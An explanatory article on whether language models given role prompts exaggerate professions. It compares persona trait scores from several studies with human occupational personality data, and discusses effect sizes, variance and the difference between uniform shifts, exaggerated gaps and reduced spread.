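# Why language models told to play a profession exaggerate it

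## What does it mean to say that a model caricatures a profession?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Users often start by giving it a job, such as "You are a nurse" or "You are an experienced teacher." This instruction is called a role prompt, and the character the model then presents is its persona. Businesses use role prompts to set up tutors and advisers, and social scientists use them to simulate survey respondents. Both uses draw the complaint that the persona resembles a stereotype of the job more than the varied people who do it.

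Obschonka and Fisch (2025) give a simple example in *From humans to machines*. They told ChatGPT "In this conversation, please assume the role of an entrepreneur throughout" and then gave it psychological questionnaires, repeating this 50 to 100 times in fresh chats. Three of the questions measured how strongly the respondent identifies as an entrepreneur, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (definitely). ChatGPT answered 5 to all three in all 50 runs. In the role of a manager, it still averaged 4.56.

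Fifty human founders would probably not be so unanimous, though Obschonka and Fisch had no human control group for comparison. It is also unclear exactly what is wrong with the answers. The score may be too high, the gap between entrepreneur and manager may be too wide or too narrow, or the answers may be too uniform.

### How a model comes to play a nurse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which yields a base model. Because that text comes from many kinds of writer, a base model can continue a sermon, a police report or a forum quarrel by predicting what such a writer would put next. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it curated conversations, reward it for replies that score well with a second model trained on human preferences, and sometimes train it against a written description of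 the character they want. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a model adept at predicting what one particular character, a helpful and harmless AI assistant, would say. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training draws out and refines this character from the many that the model had already learned to simulate.

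A role prompt leaves all that training in place and only adds a sentence to the text the model is continuing, so the model may well still behave like the assistant. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that it was an economist, and asked where it came from. It replied that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to push it away from the assistant character, it said it was born in São Paulo. They observed that models typically took on jobs close to the assistant's own manner, such as lawyer and researcher, while still describing themselves as AI.

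According to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), an instruction such as "Take on the role of a clinician" draws on a mixture of clinical types in the training data and doesn't produce a single, well-defined professional. The persona combines the assistant with this mixture, and either part could make it differ from real clinicians.

### Putting a number on personality

Much of the research compares personas on the Big Five, the broad traits that personality psychologists use most: openness (curiosity, readiness for new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence, self-control), extraversion (energy, sociability), agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Each trait is a continuous scale, and a set of scores on several of them is a trait profile.

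The scores come from questionnaires made up of short statements. In the fifty-item version that *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) reproduces, the extraversion items include "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot". A respondent typically rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with the first statement counts towards extraversion, but agreeing with the second counts against it, so the scorer subtracts the second rating from 6. Someone who rates the first statement 4 and the second 2 therefore scores 4 on both. The trait score is the average over all ten extraversion items. Models are scored the same way, although their habits in answering questionnaires can distort the result.

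To compare two groups, researchers often report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

The SD here pools the two groups' standard deviations, so a d of 0.5 means their averages are half a standard deviation apart. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and prefers comparing an effect with others in the same literature.

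The measure d needs particular care with language models. Obschonka and Fisch's entrepreneur persona averaged 4.61 on openness and their manager persona 4.18, a difference of less than half a point on a five-point scale. Yet d was 2.69, more than three times the conventional threshold for "large". This is because d divides the difference by the standard deviation, and the scores varied little from run to run, with standard deviations of only 0.11 and 0.20. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the same difference would have given a d of about 0.7. Obschonka and Fisch attribute their large effects partly to this low variance.

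### What makes a portrait a caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) bases its working definition of caricature on David Perkins, who in 1975 called a caricature "a symbol that exaggerates measurements relative to individuating norms". On this view, a caricature has to exaggerate, and the features it exaggerates have to be the ones that set its subject apart, which is called individuation. A cartoonist can caricature a long-nosed politician by lengthening his nose but not by giving him antlers, since nobody would recognise him by them.

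Cheng and colleagues turned this into a test for written text and applied it to GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. In one setting, they asked it for 100 online comments for each combination of a kind of person and a topic. For comparison, they also generated comments on the same topic by an unspecified "person", and comments by the same kind of person with no topic stated.

To measure individuation, they trained a classifier to distinguish the persona's comments from those of the unspecified person, and used its accuracy on comments held back from training as the score. An accuracy of 50 percent is no better than chance, and a persona indistinguishable from the default cannot be a caricature.

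Exaggeration took more work. Cheng and colleagues collected the words that most distinguish the persona's topicless comments from the default comments on the topic. They converted both sets of words into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and drew an axis from the topic's words to the persona's. Every comment then has a similarity s to that axis, and the score is

exaggeration = (s_persona+topic − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

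A score of 0 means that the persona's comments stick to the topic as closely as the unspecified person's do. A score of 1 means that they read as if the persona had been given no topic. When the topic was how to read guitar music, for example, GPT-4's "nonbinary person" wrote largely about gender and authenticity, while its "man" praised a clear guide to sheet music. Broad topics such as health drew higher scores than narrow ones.

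The test has limits that matter here, including that none of its 15 personas was a profession. A text can also score low and still contain stereotypes. GPT-4's "woman" persona scored low, yet the comments it wrote without a given topic included an enthusiastic review of a vacuum cleaner. Most importantly, the test compares each persona with GPT-4's own default. It can show that a persona departs from what the model writes for a generic person, but not whether real members of the group would have written differently.

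*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, because it applies an individuation test to human answers too. People and models produced word associations for various social groups, and classifiers could tell the groups apart much more easily from the models' associations. But the human answers were predictions of how a group would respond, so the study compares the models with other people's ideas of the group.

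The natural yardstick for a profession is a human baseline, meaning the trait scores or behaviour of people who do the job. Psychologists had to think about such yardsticks long before language models existed, and *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes* (Judd and Park, 1993) examines how to assess a stereotype's accuracy.

### Three ways to miss the human baseline

A model can differ from the baseline by a uniform shift, where every simulated profession departs from it in the same direction, for example by being too agreeable. It can also show an exaggerated gap, where two simulated professions differ more than the real ones do, or reduced spread, where simulated members of one profession are more alike than its real members are.

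For any one trait, a straight line separates the shift from the gaps:

m_j = a + b·h_j + e_j

For each profession j, the human score h_j is the average among its members minus the human average over all the professions in the comparison, so h_j is positive when members score above that overall average. The model's score m_j is its average for the profession minus the same human average. A least-squares fit of m_j on h_j gives an intercept a, which is the uniform shift, and a slope b, which compares the model's gaps between professions with the human gaps. If b is 1, the model separates the professions as widely as people do, and if b is 2, twice as widely. If b is between 0 and 1, the model understates the differences, and if b is below 0, it reverses them. The residual e_j is the error specific to profession j that the line does not account for.

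The following average agreeableness scores, on a five-point scale, are invented, and the real differences between jobs may be smaller.

| Profession | Human average | h_j | Model average | m_j | a + b·h_j | e_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial lawyers | 3.4 | −0.3 | 3.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Accountants | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Nurses | 4.0 | +0.3 | 4.5 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

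The best-fitting line has a = 0.3 and b = 2. So the model makes professionals too agreeable by 0.3 points overall, and it doubles the gap between nurses and trial lawyers from 0.6 to 1.2. For the lawyers, the upward shift and the exaggerated gap nearly cancel, so someone who tested only them would find a simulated average that is almost right and miss both errors. For the nurses, the two errors add together. Accountants are exactly at the human norm and have no difference to exaggerate, so their excess of 0.5 is the shift plus an error specific to accountants.

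Three professions are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real study needs many more, with a separate line fitted for each trait. It also needs reasonably large human samples, because chance error in h_j tends to flatten the fitted slope, which can hide a real exaggeration.

The formula uses only averages, so measuring reduced spread requires a separate comparison of variances. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6 among both real nurses and real trial lawyers, and 0.15 among their simulated counterparts. The simulated variance is then a sixteenth of the human variance. Cohen's d between nurses and lawyers is 1 among people and 8 in the model, because the gap between the averages doubles and the standard deviation falls to a quarter.

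Individuation scores have the same weakness. When Cheng and colleagues moved from online comments to an interview format, the classifier's average accuracy rose above 95 percent for every persona. They attribute the increase to the interview answers varying less, which makes any two groups easier to tell apart. On a strict reading of their definition, only a slope above 1 counts as caricature, because it enlarges a real difference between professions. A uniform shift that makes nurses and lawyers equally too kind leaves the difference between them unchanged.

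There is good evidence for both wide gaps and narrow spreads outside the study of professions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to replace human subjects with models, reports large replication efforts in which the models' effects correlated with the human ones but were larger on average. It also cites several other comparisons that found less variance in model answers than in human ones. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) offers a precedent for a single amplification factor. It uses one, k, for the links between traits, and attributes much of the amplification to less noise in the models' answers. Internal consistency, the degree to which items for the same trait agree, averaged 0.87 in the models and 0.75 in people. Random noise in people's answers inflates their standard deviations and so shrinks the human d, but it largely cancels out in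 a group average, which is a reason to estimate b from raw averages.

The departures also point to different causes. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, distinguish a model's default persona from stereotypes attached to an assigned role. The default persona was happy, conscientious and agreeable unless something in the prompt overrode it. Of their six occupations, only the economist came out introverted. A default persona like this would raise or lower a. A stereotype would push b above 1 if it exaggerates a real difference, and would appear in e_j if the difference does not exist. Narrow spread may need neither, since a job title alone provides little that would make a model's answers vary.

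Correcting one departure can make another worse. Suppose a developer decides from the invented nurses that the model is too agreeable, and lowers every persona's agreeableness by 0.3 points. This removes the average error, but the trial lawyers drop to 3.0, further from the human 3.4 than before, and the gap between them and the nurses is still twice as wide as it should be. Narrowing that gap requires data on how much real practitioners differ. Fuller descriptions of individual nurses might restore some variety among them, but if their average stays at 4.5, they are still half a point too agreeable.

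## How much do real practitioners differ from one profession to another?

The largest published survey of personality by occupation is *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations* (Anni, Vainik and Mõttus, 2024). It used data from the Estonian Biobank, a volunteer research collection that covers about a fifth of Estonia's adults. The survey's 68,540 participants filled in a long personality questionnaire and typed in their job title. For 19,989 of them, someone who knew them, usually a partner or relative, answered the same questions about them.

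Anni and colleagues sorted the job titles into the categories of an international classification. They dropped categories with fewer than 25 people, which left 263 occupations, and took a random 1,000 people from the very largest. They also removed the average effects of age and gender and put each trait on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

Occupation accounted for 7 percent of the variance in openness, 4 percent in extraversion, 3 percent in neuroticism, and 2 percent each in agreeableness and conscientiousness. The remaining 93 to 98 percent was variation among people in the same job. Ratings by partners and relatives gave similar shares, from 3 to 7 percent.

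The six occupations below are among the more distinctive. A dash means the score was not among the ten highest or ten lowest for that trait, so it was between 45.9 and 55.4.

| Occupation | People | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual artists | 208 | 58.5 | 45.6 | – | – | 55.1 |
| Psychologists | 245 | 56.5 | 46.5 | – | 54.3 | – |
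| Journalists | 219 | – | 46.2 | – | – | 53.9 |
| Software developers | 876 | – | – | 44.9 | 53.0 | – |
| Sales and marketing managers | 1,000 | – | – | 54.3 | 47.3 | – |
| Finance managers | 393 | – | 53.4 | – | – | 46.7 |

Many jobs have no such profile. In 57 percent of the occupations, all five averages were within 3 points of 50. Lawyers and primary-school teachers, two obvious candidates for a role prompt, are not in any of the lists of extremes.

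Some individual questionnaire items separated the occupations better than the broad traits did. Occupation accounted for 12 percent of the variance in "Want to be in charge" and 9 percent in "Need a creative outlet". Managers score high on the first and actors on the second, as expected for items that come close to describing the work itself.

Adjusting for age and gender helps a psychologist isolate the effect of occupation, but it is less suited to a comparison with role prompts, because "You are a nurse" specifies neither. If most real nurses are women, their average reflects that, and the persona's average should too. Without the adjustment, occupation's share rises to 8 percent for openness, 7 percent for extraversion and neuroticism, and 4 percent for agreeableness, while conscientiousness stays at 2 percent.

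### What a few percent looks like

Variance is in squared units, so its square root is easier to picture. If occupation explains 5 percent of the variance in a trait, the occupational averages have a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.22 of the spread among individuals. Take one occupation that is one such deviation above the overall average and another that is one below. If the averages follow a bell curve, these two would rank about 42nd from the top and 42nd from the bottom of the 263. With η² as the share of variance explained, the difference between them is

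d = 2√η² / √(1 − η²) = 0.447 / 0.975 ≈ 0.46

Two bell curves of equal width overlap by 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. Here the overlap is 82 percent. If one person is picked at random from each occupation, the one from the higher-scoring occupation has the higher score 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The same calculations give the following results for other shares.

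| Variance explained by occupation | Deviation of the averages | d, two deviations apart | Overlap | Chance that the member of the higher-scoring occupation scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (agreeableness, conscientiousness) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 89% | 58% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 82% | 63% |
| 7% (openness) | 0.26 | 0.55 | 78% | 65% |
| 12% ("Want to be in charge") | 0.35 | 0.74 | 71% | 70% |

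Some real pairs of professions differ much more. Sales and marketing managers averaged 9.4 points higher than software developers on extraversion (d ≈ 0.9). If one manager and one developer were picked at random, the developer would still be the more extraverted about one time in four. The widest gap in openness, between visual artists and crane operators, is a d of about 1.5. Obschonka and Fisch's entrepreneur and manager personas differed by a d of 2.69, largely because the model's answers varied so little.

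Agreeableness gaps are smaller. The d of 1 between the invented nurses and trial lawyers is slightly larger than the gap between the most agreeable occupation in the Estonian data (electronics engineers) and the least agreeable (a residual category of sales workers). On the five-point scale in that example, a d of 0.29 would be a gap of about 0.17 points, compared with 0.6 for a d of 1.

Sampling error can easily hide differences of this size. With 25 people in an occupation, the standard error of their average is 0.2 of an individual standard deviation, more than the 0.14 by which occupations typically differ in agreeableness. Anni and colleagues corrected for this by moving the average of each small occupation towards the average of its broader category, halfway for a group of 25 and 6 percent of the way for a group of 100. A researcher who compares a model with a few dozen nurses and a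 few dozen lawyers probably can't tell whether it exaggerates the difference in agreeableness between the two professions.

The same percentages imply that the standard deviation within an occupation is typically 96 to 99 percent of that in the whole sample, so members of one profession vary nearly as much as people in general. Occupations with higher average conscientiousness or extraversion tended to be more uniform in that trait, perhaps because they select for it more strictly.

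### What the British surveys add

*The Relationship Between Personality and Job Satisfaction Across Occupations* (Törnroos, Jokela and Hakulinen, 2019) covered 22,787 British employees in 25 broad occupational groups. Occupation explained 1 to 4 percent of the variance in personality traits, again with the highest share for openness. Anni and colleagues also got 1 to 4 percent when they merged their occupations into 43 broad groups, so the two surveys may differ mainly in how finely they divide jobs.

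In the British data, the group that includes nurses, who are stereotyped as kindly, scored only slightly above the average employee for agreeableness. The official classification puts nurses among "health and social welfare associate professionals", whose estimated average was 13.69 on a scale from 0 to 18, compared with 13.59 for all employees. The standard deviation was 3.01, so the difference was about 0.03 standard deviations. Nurses themselves could well score higher, because the group also contains other health and welfare jobs and the questionnaire had only three items per trait. Personal care workers had the highest average, at 14.12.

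Wolfram (2023) reported larger shares, 7 to 10 percent, across 360 British occupations. Anni and colleagues suggest this is because Wolfram did not adjust for age and gender, and used information about the jobs themselves to estimate the scores. They also point out that the questionnaire was again a three-item one, and that all its neuroticism items were about anxiety, which may be the part of that trait that varies most with work.

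The Estonian survey and Wolfram's share 217 occupations, and their rankings of these occupations correlated between 0.48 and 0.71, depending on the trait. This is substantial agreement for two countries and two quite different questionnaires. But when Anni and colleagues adjusted their scores for age and gender, the correlation for agreeableness was only 0.25. Electronics engineers ranked as the most agreeable in Estonia, while Wolfram found electrical engineers among the least agreeable. The human ranking of professions is least settled for agreeableness, the trait that role-prompted models are most often suspected of exaggerating.

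### Are people's own stereotypes any better?

In *Personality traits that typify job roles revealed in study*, the University of Edinburgh said the Estonian results show that stereotypes about jobs are largely true. Many of the averages are in the direction most people would guess: actors are extraverted, artists are open, and pilots are calm. The Estonian Flight Academy screens its applicants for stress tolerance, which probably contributes to the pilots' result. However, the researchers relied on their own judgement when they called the results "intuitive". They did not ask the public how extraverted they think actors are, so the survey cannot show whether people get the size of the difference right.

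Anni and colleagues compared workers' average personality scores in each occupation with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database in which workers or experts rate how important various "work styles" are to each job. Across 213 occupations, the importance of social orientation correlated 0.48 with workers' average extraversion. The importance of concern for others correlated only 0.08 with their average agreeableness, and the importance of attention to detail only 0.08 with their average conscientiousness. The qualities a job calls for are therefore a poor guide to how its workers score on these last two traits. Anni and colleagues suggest that employers everywhere want conscientious people, which leaves little difference in conscientiousness between jobs.

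Some evidence that people exaggerate comes from neighbouring subjects. Conlon and Patel, in *What Jobs Come to Mind*, found that first-year students in the United States greatly overestimate how often a degree leads to its most typical job. In figures from an early version of the work, reported in Managerial Econ's *Truth in education* (2022), 62 percent of prospective psychology majors expected to become counsellors, against 21 percent who actually do that job. For communications and journalism, the figures were 42 percent and 4 percent. Some of this may be hope, since the students were predicting their own careers. But in an implicit association test, which measures how closely people link two ideas, the strength of the link between a major and its typical career strongly predicted the errors.

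Gender stereotypes offer a comparison that does involve personality. PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude depending on the criterion* reports research in which people got the direction of a difference right in 85 percent of cases. They overestimated differences in personality but underestimated those in cognitive abilities and in the jobs men and women hold. Their beliefs, averaged over participants, correlated 0.77 with the real differences. This correlation does not measure exaggeration, because it would be the same if people doubled every difference.

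*Exaggerating Accessible Differences* proposes that such errors arise because the attributes that first come to mind for a group are the ones people believe set it apart most. Since beliefs contain error, the differences that seem largest are more likely than others to be overestimated. In the paper's experiments, women were more socially sensitive than men, but by less than people believed. If beliefs about jobs work the same way, the trait that first comes to mind for a profession would be the most likely to be exaggerated.

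### What the baseline leaves out

The Estonian sample was about 70 percent women and had too many managers and professionals and too few manual workers. Results from Britain give some reason to think the findings apply in other countries, but only in similar ones. Job titles are also imprecise, since one category can include both a war reporter and a food columnist. Anni and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified jobs may have led them to underestimate some differences.

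Practitioners' average traits can also shift with time in the job. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) found, according to a summary by the German science news service idw, that people with similar traits choose similar occupations, those who differ most from their colleagues are more likely to leave, and those who stay grow more alike. An "experienced teacher" may therefore need a slightly different baseline from a new one.

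Personality scores also don't measure how people behave at work. In Estonia, partners and spouses supplied 56 percent of the second opinions, and other relatives and friends supplied most of the rest, so these ratings largely describe people outside work. A nurse of average agreeableness may still be reliably gentle with patients, because the job requires it and nurses are trained to do it. A persona that comforts a patient warmly could therefore accurately portray a nurse at work, even if its questionnaire answers score a full standard deviation higher on agreeableness than nurses' own answers.

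## Do role prompts produce exaggerated trait profiles?

Obschonka and Fisch gave ChatGPT questionnaires that went beyond entrepreneurial identity, covering more than twenty characteristics, including the Big Five, appetite for risk, narcissism, optimism and fear of failure. They collected the answers through the ChatGPT website in October and November 2024. Most came from GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, because the larger model had a message limit. They switched off ChatGPT's memory and put a reminder to stay in the role before every questionnaire. They ran the Big Five and risk questions about 100 times per role, and most other scales 50 times.

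Some of the results fit the stereotype of a founder. The widest gap was in narcissism. The entrepreneur persona gave the narcissistic answer to 73 percent of 16 questions and the manager persona to 41 percent, a difference of about five questions (d = 3.81). The entrepreneur was also more optimistic and proactive, and rated its willingness to take risks at 8 out of 10, compared with 6 for the manager.

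Three other results are the opposite of what a simple caricature of a bold founder would produce. The entrepreneur persona scored higher than the manager persona on fear of failure (d = 1.76), and lower on achievement motivation (d = −0.47) and on the belief that it controls what happens to it (d = −0.89). The fear-of-failure questions concern matters such as funding a venture, which may be why the entrepreneur persona scored higher on them.

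The gaps also shrank when the personas had to make a decision or an estimate. The entrepreneur put an average of 89,000 euros into a hypothetical investment of up to 100,000 euros, and the manager put in 81,800. That is a d of 0.63, compared with 2.73 for agreement with statements about taking risks. Obschonka and Fisch also had both personas give a range of years for each of ten events, such as the peak of the world's population, and treated a narrow range as a sign of overconfidence. The two personas' answers did not differ significantly on seven of the ten questions. On two of the other three, the entrepreneur gave the wider, more cautious range.

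Obschonka and Fisch conclude that the entrepreneur persona resembles an average human entrepreneur. They also warn that role prompts may amplify stereotypes and ignore how much real entrepreneurs vary, and that the training data may exaggerate, simplify or misplace the differences between entrepreneurs and other people. They deliberately left out a human control group because they wanted to know whether the model's answers formed a coherent profile. But a coherent profile can still be a caricature, and the only way to check is to compare it with data on people.

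### What real entrepreneurs are like

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies, compared human entrepreneurs with managers on the Big Five. Entrepreneurs scored higher on openness and conscientiousness and lower on agreeableness and neuroticism, but the two groups did not differ in extraversion. The table compares these findings with the results for GPT-4o mini.

| Trait | Entrepreneur persona | Manager persona | Gap in points | Reported d | Human entrepreneurs, compared with managers |
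|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.61 | 4.18 | +0.43 | 2.69 | Higher |
| Extraversion | 4.30 | 3.97 | +0.32 | 1.83 | No difference |
| Agreeableness | 4.41 | 4.61 | −0.20 | −1.26 | Lower |
| Conscientiousness | 4.51 | 4.55 | −0.04 | −0.32 | Higher |
| Neuroticism | 2.09 | 2.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Lower |

GPT-4o mini got the direction right for openness and agreeableness. It missed the differences in conscientiousness and neuroticism, so its entrepreneur lacks the diligence and calm that distinguish real entrepreneurs from managers. It also added a difference in extraversion, which fits the popular image of a founder pitching to investors. However, results from the human studies varied considerably on every trait except agreeableness, so some kinds of entrepreneur may well be more extraverted than managers.

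The human differences were small on each trait, and the meta-analysis also allows a rough upper limit. The multiple correlation R, which measures how well all five traits together distinguish entrepreneurs from managers, was 0.37. If the two groups are equal in size, the best weighted combination of the traits separates them by

d = 2R / √(1 − R²) = 0.74 / 0.93 ≈ 0.80

No single trait can separate the groups by more than the best combination of traits does, so the human gap on each trait should be below a d of about 0.8. The reported d for the personas' openness is more than three times that.

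### Dividing by the right spread

That comparison makes the differences between personas look too large relative to the human ones. The human d divides by the variation between people, but the personas' d divides by the variation between repeated runs of one prompt, which for openness was only about 0.16 points.

A fairer calculation keeps the gap in points and divides it by a human standard deviation. The best choice would be the standard deviation for the same openness questionnaire. A rough stand-in comes from Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026), in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, who give human norms for a questionnaire on narcissism and two other unpleasant traits. It also uses a scale from 1 to 5, and the standard deviations among its 998 respondents ranged from 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the trait. With these values, the openness gap of 0.426 points becomes

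d = 0.426 / 0.62 ≈ 0.7 to d = 0.426 / 0.53 ≈ 0.8

On the same basis, d falls to between 0.5 and 0.6 for extraversion and to between −0.3 and −0.4 for agreeableness. The gap in conscientiousness almost disappears.

Most of the apparent exaggeration therefore came from the denominator, but some remains. If a "small" human difference means a d between 0.2 and 0.5, the openness gap is still 1.4 to 4 times as wide as the human one. Openness alone separates the two personas about as well as all five traits together separate real entrepreneurs from real managers. The agreeableness gap, however, is about the size we would expect among people.

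The stand-in for the standard deviation of people's openness scores could be wrong. If the true value were 0.85, the model's d would be only 0.5, and it would be hard to argue that the model exaggerates at all.

### The same persona on another day

The gaps are also less certain than the small run-to-run variation suggests, because the average of a hundred runs in one batch can be very precise and still differ in the next batch. Obschonka and Fisch tested the entrepreneur persona on GPT-4o mini a second time, to compare it with other jobs. Its average extraversion rose from 4.30 in the main test to 4.60 in the second, nearly as much as the gap between entrepreneur and manager. Agreeableness fell from 4.41 to 4.16, more than the gap between the two jobs. OpenAI may have changed the model between the tests, or the selection of questionnaires may have affected the averages.

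Obschonka and Fisch repeated part of the test on the full GPT-4o and found that the averages closely matched those from the smaller model. But small shifts in two averages can greatly change the gap between them. On GPT-4o, the entrepreneur was 0.06 points more conscientious and 0.06 points less neurotic than the manager. Both differences are now in the same direction as in humans, although each is only about a tenth of a human standard deviation. The extraversion gap grew to 0.42 points.

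The check is inconclusive for openness because two appendix tables give different averages for GPT-4o's entrepreneur persona, 4.598 and 4.958. Its other scores are identical in both tables, so someone presumably swapped two digits. Since the manager averaged 4.566, the gap is either 0.03 points, which would mean the exaggeration has vanished, or 0.39 points, which is almost as large as before.

The narcissism gap halved on GPT-4o, where 47 percent of the entrepreneur's answers were narcissistic, compared with 32 percent of the manager's. The figure for ChatGPT without a role was 11 percent. It was 4 percent for a "startup mentor" chatbot, which was built to advise founders without playing one, so talk of business alone does not produce the effect, and the instruction to be an entrepreneur seems to matter.

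### Artists and accountants

Entrepreneurs and managers do fairly similar work, which leaves a model little to exaggerate. For stronger contrasts, the second batch uses occupations that Obschonka and Fisch chose from psychologist John Holland's scheme, which sorts work into six types. They took a farmer, a scientist, an artist, a teacher and an accountant as typical examples of the five types besides the entrepreneur's. GPT-4o mini played each one 50 times and gave these average scores.

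| Persona | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | 4.54 | 4.41 | 4.60 | 4.16 | 2.15 |
| Artist | 4.94 | 3.33 | 3.47 | 4.10 | 3.09 |
| Scientist | 4.23 | 4.53 | 2.79 | 4.05 | 2.49 |
| Farmer | 3.23 | 4.31 | 3.31 | 4.56 | 2.32 |
| Teacher | 4.30 | 4.46 | 3.93 | 4.58 | 2.36 |
| Accountant | 3.10 | 4.60 | 2.51 | 4.07 | 2.53 |

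The model's accountant matches the stereotype of someone careful, quiet and not very curious. Its extraversion is 2.09 points below the entrepreneur's, with a reported d of 10.07. When calculated with human standard deviations, d is still between 3.4 and 4.0. In the Estonian survey, even sales and marketing managers and software developers differed by a d of only about 0.9.

The survey's visual artists and finance managers allow a closer comparison with the artist and accountant personas. Finance managers are the closest occupation to accountants with published scores at hand. Their openness was not among the extremes, so only a range is available. The differences below are in human standard deviations and use the same stand-in values for the model as before.

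| Trait | Artist persona minus accountant persona | Estonian visual artists minus finance managers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +3.0 to +3.5 | +0.3 to +1.3 |
| Conscientiousness | −2.1 to −2.4 | −0.8 |
| Neuroticism | +0.9 to +1.1 | +0.8 |

The artist persona differs in the same direction as real artists on all three traits. But its conscientiousness gap is more than two and a half times as wide as the human one, and its openness gap is at least twice as wide. The openness gap also exceeds the widest gap in the Estonian survey, a d of about 1.5. The persona exaggerates neuroticism little, if at all.

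Agreeableness was the trait that varied least across the six personas, as one might expect from a model that is agreeable in most roles. Even so, the teacher persona scored 0.54 points higher than the scientist persona. That gap is 0.9 to 1.0 human standard deviations, about the same as the gap between the most and least agreeable of the 263 Estonian occupations.

This is the best evidence here for exaggerated gaps, and the margin is large enough that a moderately wrong standard deviation wouldn't erase it. But it comes from one small model, and the Estonian study used a different questionnaire and adjusted its scores for age and gender. Six occupations chosen as typical of different kinds of work should also differ more than six chosen at random. That choice doesn't explain the openness gap, though, because no two Estonian occupations differed by even half as much.

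### Teachers beside teachers

The human figures so far have come from separate studies, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*) gave the same questionnaires to 100 working teachers and to 14 models prompted with "Please play the role of a teacher". The teachers worked at every level from primary school to university and had between a few years and more than 25 years of experience.

One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six traits. Four correspond roughly to openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. The others are honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, and emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety and sentimentality. The second questionnaire measures 13 qualities relevant to teaching. The models rated each statement separately, ten times, on a scale from 0 to 6, and Jiang and colleagues kept the most frequent answer.

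When playing teachers, the 14 models scored higher on honesty-humility and lower on emotionality than real teachers did, averaging 5.1 and 2.7. The human teachers scored lower than every model on 18 of the 60 HEXACO statements. Six of these statements belong to honesty-humility and four each to agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. The human teachers scored higher than every model on only two statements, both about emotionality.

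On the second questionnaire, real teachers were quieter, less composed, less confident and less candid than the models' teachers. GPT-4.1 gave its teacher the maximum score of 6.00 for integrity and self-discipline, for persistence, and for being practical and objective. Jiang and colleagues call the result an "overperformative personality", an idealised character without a real person's flexibility.

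Idealised teachers were common among these models, but some models produced much less perfect ones. QwQ-32B scored 5.90 on honesty-humility, while Qwen2.5-32B, another Alibaba model of the same size, scored only 3.90. Larger models tended to score higher on the HEXACO.

It is less clear that this is a caricature of teachers in particular. Honesty and calm are just as desirable in a plumber or a pharmacist, and Jiang and colleagues tested no other profession. Their results therefore can't distinguish a shift shared by all professions from an exaggerated difference between teachers and everyone else. The scores in Obschonka and Fisch's second batch suggest that both could be happening. GPT-4o mini made its teacher the most agreeable of the six personas, but all six averaged at least 4 for agreeableness.

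The study also can't show whether simulated teachers vary too little. Keeping only the most frequent of ten answers removes most of the variation between runs, and the prompt described the same unnamed teacher every time.

### The senior expert and the dark traits

Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck tested 12 models for less flattering traits using the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on Machiavellianism (calculating manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of remorse). Each model answered every item about 100 times for each of 17 personas, which produced more than 540,000 answers.

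Kratzke and colleagues varied their personas by age, gender and religion, but left out professions because they considered them too complex to reduce to a controlled prompt. A few of the age personas still mention work: a 24-year-old trainee, a 36-year-old employee and a 54-year-old "senior-expert". The trainee and the employee scored almost the same as a persona described only as "human". The expert scored higher on narcissism and lower on psychopathy.

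People averaged 2.83 on narcissism, while the models averaged 3.13 as a plain "human" and 3.44 as the expert. The models therefore scored 0.57 human standard deviations above people before the prompt mentioned age or expertise, and the expert persona added another 0.59. Someone who tested only the expert persona might attribute the entire excess of 1.16 to the role. Kratzke and colleagues suspect that the words "senior expert" suggest status and authority. Age is unlikely to explain the rise, because the models scored lower as a 72-year-old pensioner than as the plain "human".

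Kratzke and colleagues report the expert role's extra narcissism as an effect of 0.32, which counts as small but understates the difference relative to how much people vary. They divided by the variation across all combinations of model and questionnaire item, about 0.97 points, and answers to single items vary much more than people's average scores on a whole scale. Dividing by the human standard deviation for narcissism, 0.53, makes the effect nearly twice as large. Their denominator is therefore too large for a comparison with people, whereas Obschonka and Fisch's was too small.

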